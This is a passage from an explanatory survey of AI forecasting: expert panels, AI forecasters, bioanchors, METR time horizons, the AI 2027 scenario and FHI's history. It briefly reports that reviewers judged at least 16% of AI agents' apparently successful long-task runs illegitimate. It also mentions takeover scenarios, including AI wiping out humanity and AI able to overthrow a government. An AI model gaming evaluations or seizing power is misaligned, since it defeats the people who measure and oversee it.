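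Repeating a question also shows how opinions change. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panellists rated how much AI would affect society by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 includes agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Most people changed their ratings by less than one level, and the public's ratings hardly changed.

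The median expert's AGI date of 2050 came from the same spring survey. The survey's definition of AGI set the bar at the 90th percentile of professionals, but a footnote to the published results gives a higher bar, "the top human performance". Assuming that AGI arrives this century, the experts gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who had been more cautious than the experts in 2022, gave an earlier median of 2047.

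Some of the panel's near-term forecasts went out of date almost immediately. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The following spring, the median expert expected the longest task time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before that survey closed.

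Two later waves covered harms and benefits. In the first, held in May and June 2026 and reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. They also gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count as such a restriction because the models had already been released.

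The latest published wave, from June and July, covered the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a median forecast that American life expectancy will reach 95 by 2100 if AI advances rapidly and 85 if it advances slowly. Experts expected little change in life satisfaction in either case.

### Testing the Millennium Prize forecast

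In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The respondents included 277 experts (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert gave 60% for 2040, but a quarter gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%.

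About fourteen months later, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI had already released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Understanding AI reported that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis therefore exists, but the forecasting question has not resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute recognises the solution. Clay's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Even if Alpöge's release counted as publication, the Riemann hypothesis could not count as solved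 before November 2028. The Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved before AI, took seven years to go through this process. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reported that the Clay institute's president, Martin Bridson, said in early December that the institute had not decided whether to award a prize for the proof, because the rules came from "a pre-AI era".

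Five specialists would also have to agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution probably could not have been produced without it. They seem likely to agree on this for the Riemann proof, although Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a separate draft proof without AI, which is more than 900 pages long and still has problems.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, read these rules closely. He gave only 2% for 2027, because the two-year wait would rule out almost any new proof. That forecast will almost certainly look excellent even though AI solved the mathematics in 2026. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, well above the median panellist. He gave more weight to a statement by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems.

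If the question resolves as "yes", the median forecast of 60% will earn a respectable Brier score of 0.16. The experts did less well on timing. The median expert gave only about a 20% chance by 2030, although the two-year rule explains some of that caution. The rule doesn't explain the caution in other forecasts. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, human and AI superforecasters in summer 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, said that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

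### A share of votes reported as a probability

Another of the panel's headline results needed correcting. The survey asked experts what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported the answers as if they were probabilities of the scenarios themselves, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress.

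Suppose two panellists, Fay and Gus, both answer 30% for "rapid". Fay thinks there is a 30% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will choose "rapid", and a 70% chance that nobody will. Gus is sure the evidence will be mixed, and that 30% of people will choose "rapid" and 70% will choose "moderate". Fay therefore gives "rapid" a 30% chance of winning the vote, while Gus gives it no chance. A reader can't tell from their identical answers how likely either of them thinks rapid progress is.

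Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum pointed this out within weeks, and one of them, who writes as titotal, published a full analysis. One of the paper's authors at first defended the wording. The Forecasting Research Institute then changed the paper and *Introducing LEAP*, its forum post announcing the results. The corrected statement is that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

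The change weakens one of the paper's main conclusions. Murphy and colleagues used the 23% as evidence that most experts reject AI company leaders' predictions of human-level AI by 2026 to 2029. The later AGI question avoids the problem because respondents estimate the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists.

### AI systems that forecast

Since 2025, AI systems have become about as good as the best human forecasters on short-term questions. A typical system breaks a question into parts, searches for recent information, gets forecasts from several language models and combines them. According to Hindustan Times, a human superforecasting team can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and answers in ten minutes.

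The institute tracks these systems on ForecastBench, which draws questions from regularly updated data, such as share prices, and from prediction websites. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model (*How well can large language models predict the future?*). Asked when AI would overtake superforecasters, the median superforecaster on a panel said 2028 and the median expert said 2030, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

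*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells human superforecasts, disputed the comparison. It points out that the human scores came from a single round in 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers. Teams usually forecast better than individuals. The institute acknowledged that its human baseline was ageing and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

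Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems were copying prediction markets. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench reliably beat the market prices, and neither did the superforecasters. A system could therefore match the superforecasters on market questions by copying the market price.

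Live contests avoid the outdated baseline. Metaculus regularly sets ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the AI team trailed by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in the summer. The summer gap was too small to distinguish from chance, though four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

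In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he has since changed his mind. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he suggests that people often use judgement because they lack time for analysis, whereas an AI can look up the history behind nearly every part of a forecast. He has a stake in the question because he works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company.

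Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because they thought human forecasters were already close to the limit set by chance. AI matching the best human forecasters is consistent with this prediction, but the prediction will have been wrong if AI becomes much better than them over the next year or two.

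### Where the record of AI forecasters runs out

The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, and good AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check their forecasts over several years. Developers can instead test a model on past events that it supposedly doesn't know about. But information about the outcomes can leak into such tests, and *AI Forecasting in 2026* treats claims of superhuman performance based on them as inconclusive.

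Policy also depends on conditional forecasts, which are predictions of what will happen if someone takes a particular action. In the institute's tests in about 2025, AI systems did much worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement, but they told Astral Codex Ten that AI systems were probably still behind top superforecasters.

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show a policymaker what effect a policy would have. Suppose countries tend to pass strict AI laws only after serious accidents. A forecaster could then correctly predict that countries with strict laws will have more accidents, even if the laws prevent some. To separate cause from correlation, the institute's researchers are testing AI on Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. They can return to a saved game, change one decision and see what difference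 it makes, which nobody can do with a real country.

Forecasts about AI itself are another weak point. AI forecasters underestimated AI progress in 2026, as human superforecasters had since 2022. Some researchers see this as a single run of bad luck across closely related questions. Others suspect the superforecasters' usual method, which is to start with how often similar things have happened and adjust a little. That works badly if progress is much faster than it used to be. Telling an AI to assume faster progress doesn't solve the problem, because the AI then raises all its forecasts about AI without working through the consequences.

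### Are extinction probabilities any use to governments?

Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience partly because they distrust estimates of existential risk. In a 2024 essay, they argued that before imposing burdensome restrictions, a government owes people a justification they can examine, and that a probability provides one only if it has a sound basis. Narayanan co-wrote the expert panel's founding paper, so he doesn't object to forecasting itself.

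They considered three possible bases for estimating the chance that AI causes extinction. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past cases of AI causing extinction, and the extinction of other species is a poor comparison. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics, but there is no comparable theory of AI. The third basis is personal judgement, which deserves trust when the forecaster has a good record on similar questions, but nobody has such a record for extinction.

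A forecasting track record would be hard to build even for rare events that people could survive, because the Brier score barely penalizes errors in small probabilities. If each event in a set has a true probability of 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% is ten times too high but adds only (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.00008 to the expected score. Underestimates are just as hard to spot. If the true probability were 1%, there would still be a 37% chance that none of 100 independent events happened, in which case a forecast of 0.1% would score slightly better than the correct forecast of 1%.

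People's estimates of tiny probabilities can also depend heavily on the answer format. In a survey the institute published in 2023, respondents who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median estimate of 5%. The median was 1 in 15 million among those who answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other rare events for comparison. In surveys of AI researchers, answers have varied much less when organisers changed the wording of questions, but the organisers did not test this change of format.

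Defenders of such estimates reply that governments rely on them even when nobody writes them down, and that writing down a number at least lets other people challenge it. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten says that one of the worst objections to forecasting is that nobody can know a figure as precise as 11%. But his example is an election, where forecasters have track records, and Narayanan and Kapoor object to numbers that lack one.

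Another reply is that governments may not need to know which estimate is right. A 0.38% chance of extinction is still very large for an event that would kill eight billion people, and it could justify the same spending on research as a 3% chance. This argument holds for inexpensive measures, but whether to take a very costly one, such as a long halt to AI development, may depend on which estimate is right. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million also has no reason to accept either figure. Narayanan and Kapoor compare policies based on tiny, untestable probabilities of enormous harm to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal reward justifies believing in God.

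Comparisons between risks may be more useful than the risks themselves. In the panel's 2026 survey on harms, experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median answers depended on how fast AI progressed up to 2030:

| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

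Someone who distrusts all six numbers might still accept that faster progress means more danger. Optimists and pessimists on the panel both reasoned that society would have less time to adapt. But the claim that the danger is five times greater by 2100 relies on conditional forecasts and is as untested as the numbers behind it.

Forecasters can also replace one unanswerable question with several that events will settle. The 2022 tournament included a question on whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. A "yes" would show that both groups had badly underestimated the speed of AI progress, one of the assumptions behind their estimates of extinction risk, though it would not establish the probability of extinction.

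## Forecasts from trends, models and scenarios

In the 2022 tournament, extending the current trend worked as well as the typical participant's judgement. To forecast advanced AI this way, a forecaster has to pick a quantity that grows steadily, such as computing power, and then estimate how much of it advanced AI needs. The growth is usually easier to measure than the requirement. Most of the disagreement is about the requirement, because nobody has built such a system.

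### Dates from the brain's computing power

The simplest version compares computers with the brain. In 1997, Bostrom estimated the brain's speed and used the growth of supercomputers to project that they would match it between 2004 and 2024.

His two estimates for the brain, 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second, differ by a factor of a thousand, or about ten doublings. At 12 to 18 months per doubling, the uncertainty adds only 10 to 15 years. The great attraction of the method is that even a bad estimate of the target moves the date fairly little while the quantity grows exponentially.

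The range was also a much weaker claim than "human-level AI by 2024", because it only covered when the world's best supercomputer would be fast enough. Bostrom thought AI researchers might have to wait up to another decade for machines that fast. For the software, he offered "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would need about fifteen years to learn the brain's basic principles. In 2008 he added a note saying that he had set out the case for an early date, without denying that there was a case against it. He put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

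The hardware arrived on schedule. By October 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L performed 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, well above the lower estimate, but human-level AI did not follow. Bostrom was less accurate about the software. He thought backpropagation, the standard method of training artificial neural networks, worked for up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. Yet today's leading systems are enormous networks trained this way.

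### Biological anchors

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was one of the main funders of AI safety work, wanted a more careful estimate of when human-level AI would arrive. It asked one of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, to produce one, as Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts. Cotra shared the result, *Draft report on AI timelines*, in September 2020. Her model is now mainly of historical interest, but it shaped the debate for several years.

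Bostrom had asked how fast a computer must run to match a brain. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system. Her unit was the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. The model needs four estimates:

- how many FLOP the training would take with the methods of 2020
- how quickly better algorithms reduce that number
- how quickly computing gets cheaper
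- how much a developer will be willing to spend on one training run

The last two give the amount of computation that a developer could buy in a given year. The probability of transformative AI by that year is the probability that this amount exceeds the requirement.

The first estimate draws on biology. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and a person takes about 10⁹ seconds (32 years) to become a skilled adult, a human lifetime of learning comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. At the other extreme, the nervous systems of all our ancestors may have performed around 10⁴¹ FLOP over the course of evolution. Cotra put most of her probability between these extremes, on estimates for training a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain. These estimates are far higher if the network must act for hours, rather than seconds, before it gets feedback on how well it did. According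 to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she divided 90% of her probability among the biological anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that they were all much too low.

David Roodman's main criticism in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* was of this "ecumenical" approach. The anchors differ by up to seventeen powers of ten, so most of them must be badly wrong, and the middle of the combined forecast depends on weights chosen by judgement. Rejecting the evolution anchor as absurd, for example, can move the forecast date by years.

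Growth rates mattered just as much. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, and that spending would double every two years after reaching $1 billion in 2025. If the computation required is ten billion times (10¹⁰) more than a developer can afford today, these three trends together shrink the gap by a factor of ten about every two and a half years and close it in about 26 years. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms had been halving the computation needed for a given level of language ability about every eight months. Using that rate instead shortens the wait from 26 years to 14.

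Cotra's report gave an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that the ability to automate AI research would be enough to make AI transformative, a lower bar than the report had used. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with foreseeing that larger training runs would produce much better AI, and finds she was right on most points where her contemporaries challenged her. But it concludes that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible".

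### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

Cotra later joined METR, whose task time horizon has largely replaced computing power as the trend forecasters watch. The time horizon measures what AI can do, so forecasters don't have to guess how much computation an ability requires.

METR began by measuring easy and hard tasks on one scale, by how long they take people. The easiest were 66 single steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. On the hardest, most experts can make some progress in eight hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that METR timed people, who earned extra for speed or success. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task is two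 hours long. METR leaves out attempts by people who gave up or ran out of time, which probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are.

AI models then attempted the same tasks. For each model, METR fitted an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon, and b is how sharply success falls off on longer tasks. If h is 12 hours and b is 0.86, the model completes 80% of tasks that take a person 2.4 hours and 20% of tasks that take 60 hours. The 12 hours is how long the task takes a person, and the AI may finish it in a fraction of that time.

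METR plotted each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and drew a straight line through the points. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. That is between ten and eleven doublings in six years, or about one every seven months, the figure METR reported in 2025.

Progress since then has been faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a revised set of tasks, left the long-run doubling time at about 196 days but cut the estimate for the period since 2023 from 165 days to 131. By October the estimate was 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026).

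Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. That horizon would have to double 3.8 times to reach a working month (about 167 hours) and 7.4 times to reach a working year (2,000 hours).

| 50% time horizon | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every 129 days |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | April 2028 | June 2027 |
| One working year | May 2030 | September 2028 |

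Forecasts based on the older rate have already proved too slow. A speaker in CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days* used seven-month doublings to predict that AI would be able to complete a full day's intellectual work, with a 50% success rate, in early 2027. Opus 4.6 reached that level on METR's software tasks about a year earlier than predicted. At the start of 2026, the best measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by December. Only a month into the year, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecasts for software already felt "much too conservative". She now expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year, according to AI Productivity, but warned that the concept of a time horizon "starts to break down" at that length.

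The most recent readings are especially noisy, partly because METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. Fox points out in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that long tasks are expensive to create and check. METR first put Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours and later corrected a mistake in its calculation. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparently successful runs to be illegitimate.

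A bigger omission is work that can't be marked automatically. The tasks come mostly from software and have clear goals, whereas an employee often has to find out what the goal is or persuade a colleague to help. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google and found that AI could handle only much shorter pieces of real research. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths OpenAI recorded grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This evidence is closer than any benchmark to what most people want to know. But it covers only four months, and Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, where progress may have been fastest.

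### Two scenarios and their record

Daniel Kokotajlo has tried to forecast developments that can't be plotted on a graph. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of the next five years. OpenAI hired him a year later. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025.

In that scenario, AI agents improve gradually until 2027, when they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's contributors, sums up the rest: AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, while China steals the leading American model and an arms race begins. In one of the scenario's two endings, the companies race on and AI wipes out humanity. In the other, they slow down in time. When Kokotajlo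 and Lifland introduced the scenario, they called themselves "highly uncertain", and Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had already moved from 2027 to 2028.

Several people have since checked both stories claim by claim. One of them is Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*.

| Scenario | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | Text predictors become chatbots, then models that reason in notes to themselves, then agents | Right |
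| *What 2026 Looks Like* | The largest training run of 2024 uses about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Right |
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | AI beats people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025 | It did so in late 2022 |
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | The United States restricts chip exports to China in mid-2024 | It did so in late 2022 |
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | AI propaganda surges | Some appeared, but much less than he had feared |
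| *What 2026 Looks Like* | The internet splits into separate ideological versions | Wrong |
| *AI 2027* | AI takes over much of the coding at AI companies in early 2026 | Right |
| *AI 2027* | Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | Roughly right |
| *AI 2027* | China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | Wrong: DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete |
| *AI 2027* | By mid-2026 the leading company can keep out criminal hackers and disloyal staff | Probably wrong |

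This is an impressive record for a story written in 2021. Its misses on Diplomacy and the chip controls show that a story can be right about what will happen but badly wrong about when.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, concluded that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The scenario's largest quantitative error was to overestimate public attention to AI, as measured by one survey. The *AI 2027* forecasters chose the measures and graded their own work, so the percentage deserves some caution, but they did report errors that made them look worse.

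Outside forecasters had thought the scenario too fast. FutureSearch, whose staff studied the forecasting models behind it, expected AI development to take longer because of research bottlenecks, the companies' commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later, one of the forecasters wrote that many of the scenario's predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

### The model behind AI 2027

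The scenario came with a quantitative forecast of when AI would code better than any human, and critics objected more to this forecast than to the story. The forecast started from time horizons and gave considerable weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. Some speeding up is plausible, since anyone who can manage a two-year project can probably manage a four-year one. But if the first doubling takes 5 months, the second 4.5, the third 4.05 and so on, infinitely many doublings take 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 months. This has the odd consequence that AI reaches tasks of unlimited length in just over four years, whether it starts from tasks that take an hour or a second.

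The blogger titotal made this objection in June 2025 and argued that the data gave little support for such a curve. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the group now expected partly automated research to speed up progress less.

In a passage reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out that changing the assumption about how quickly the doublings speed up could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. He thought time horizons were too poorly defined to settle which assumption was right. According to METR, Kwa's own model, which has only eight parameters, predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

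By August 2026 the group agreed that its method had "huge weaknesses", and it now prefers to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and guessed that uplift minus one was doubling every five months. He also guessed that at an uplift of about 20, a company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI. On these guesses, uplift minus one must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

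This shifts the argument from the shape of the curve to its starting point. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated an average uplift of 4. A METR study measured between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. If the true figure were 4, the same calculation would give 13 months instead of 21.

The group's forecasts have moved back and forth in step with such estimates. Here are the median dates given by Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland:

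| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | AGI (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Full automation of coding |
| Spring 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Full automation of coding |
| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the spring revision came mostly from faster growth in time horizons and the increasing usefulness of coding agents. The November revision was larger than it looks, because replacing all the researchers is harder than replacing all the programmers.

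METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, after investigators spent 11 weeks examining the company's research. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. According to Zvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration only about a 4% chance. Kokotajlo's group calculated that, if METR was right, AI was already speeding up research as much as *AI 2027* had predicted for five months later. In August, the group had judged that the world was running behind the scenario.

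There are reasons to be careful with the new date. Outsiders can't examine much of the evidence that moved Lifland's median for replacing human researchers by about three years. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement, as Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* The benchmark scores also come from Anthropic's own index, although The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation.

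### Better at technology than at politics?

On 1 December 2026 Nardo argued that the people with the best records of predicting AI are about to become less useful. They earned those records when the main question was what AI could do, by extending straight lines on logarithmic graphs and taking the results seriously even when they sounded like science fiction. In Nardo's view, the future of AI increasingly depends on questions that can't be answered by extending a graph, such as whether the United States and China negotiate, who influences President Trump's views on AI, and whether job losses cause a populist backlash.

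The two scenarios partly support this. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots and agents but not what would happen to the internet or to China's AI companies. But two stories by overlapping authors are a small sample, and the chip export controls fit the argument poorly, since they were a political decision that Kokotajlo predicted in 2021, though he put them well over a year too late. Trend forecasters have also made many technical mistakes. Cotra's original date now looks decades too late, and METR's first doubling time soon proved too long. It may be fairer to say that technical forecasts tend to get the speed wrong, while political ones more often describe things that never happen.

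Nardo also complains that forecasts are becoming vaguer. *What 2026 Looks Like* told a single story, but the AI Futures Project now publishes wide probability distributions. This criticism is less convincing, because a story without probabilities can't be scored for calibration, and someone who is unsure ought to give a wide range.

Stronger evidence for Nardo's view is that the group no longer includes political forecasts in its timelines. Since August, it has assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention or agreed slowdown. This makes the technical forecast clearer, but anyone who wants to predict what will happen in 2028 has to estimate the chance of a slowdown separately, and companies were already delaying training runs by late 2026.

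### Patel, Erdil and the argument about research

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a widely followed podcast, used to be fairly cautious about timelines. He once gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to Limitless Podcast, and earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he said he had changed his mind, and that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was "only a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months away" (quoted in Buntz, *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*). He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*.

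AI's progress in mathematics persuaded Patel. In 2023 language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, but by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. In the passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, he argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI is unusually strong, because both contain many fairly easy discoveries that nobody has had the patience to make.

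The comparison is weak in one respect, because a computer can check a proof at once, whereas testing an idea in AI research may occupy thousands of expensive chips for weeks and still give an ambiguous answer. Easy discoveries also run out, and Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion also describes, estimate that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

How much this matters depends on how much each improvement speeds up research and how much more work the next one takes. Suppose one year of research produces an AI that doubles the speed of further research, and each later improvement doubles it again. If each improvement takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second arrives after 9 months and the third after about 7 more. The waits keep shrinking, and any number of further improvements would fit within four years of the start. If each improvement takes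 three times as much work as the last, the waits grow to 18 months, then 27, then 40, and progress slows down even though AI is doing more and more of the research. Patel's analogy with mathematics is an argument for the first case, and METR's report is some evidence for it, but neither shows how long the easy discoveries will last.

Ege Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. Patel has invested in it, so neither man has an obvious interest in playing AI down. Patel's 2025 interview *AGI is still 30 years away* gave Erdil's date as 2045 or later. By the time of a debate on 27 November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. Like Patel, he has moved his forecast earlier, but by much less.

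His main reason, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, is that agency may be much harder than specialised intelligence. An AI can be brilliant at self-contained problems and still be poor at pursuing a goal for months in a world that keeps changing. On this view, success in mathematics is weak evidence of how AI will perform in the rest of the economy, and OpenAI's modest results on real research tasks are to be expected. Erdil and his co-founder Tamay Besiroglu also doubt that intelligence alone would transform the economy. Besiroglu compared talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance.

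Others expect advanced AI even sooner than Patel does. Zvi (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees about a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI could be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Zvi himself puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline.

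Patel and Erdil are partly predicting the dates of different events, since an AI that matches every expert could still be years away from doing all the work in hospitals, in courts and on building sites. But they also disagree about the next few years. In the November debate, Erdil gave only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

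## The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford helped start the practice of surveying AI researchers and produced the study of 95 past predictions. But its members spent more effort on questions they could study without knowing when advanced AI would arrive, such as what a technology could do at its limits and which mistakes would be irreversible.

### A three-year project

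In the early 2000s Nick Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's philosophy faculty and wanted somewhere to study humanity's long-term prospects full-time. He learned that James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur, planned to fund research at Oxford on the future, and put his case to the university's fundraisers. According to the journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, the largest gift the university had ever received. A small part of the money paid for a few people to work for three years at what Bostrom named the Future of Humanity Institute.

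Bostrom hired three researchers. Their first large project, which the EU funded, was about the ethics of improving human abilities such as memory. Academic funders prefer subjects with a track record and a clear home in one discipline, and existential risk had neither. Sandberg, one of the three, recalls that the group sometimes worked on less relevant topics to bring in money.

One such project came from the reinsurance company Amlin. Insurers estimate their losses from catastrophes with a few shared computer models, so a mistake in one model can hurt many companies at once. FHI and Amlin studied this risk and in 2015 produced a system for scoring it. Sandberg thought the work was useful but not a natural fit for FHI, which later handed it to another Oxford institute.

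The main sources of money, by Sandberg's account, were these:

| Period | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Oxford Martin School, which James Martin's gift created | £1.3 million |
| 2012–2014 | Oxford Martin School, for a programme on future technology | £1.2 million |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin | £0.9 million |
| Before 2016 | Private donors | £0.76 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million |
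| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |

FHI received a little over £4 million in the eleven years up to 2016, about 60% of it from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. FHI's researchers also won $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and the European Research Council gave €2 million for work on making decisions under extreme uncertainty.

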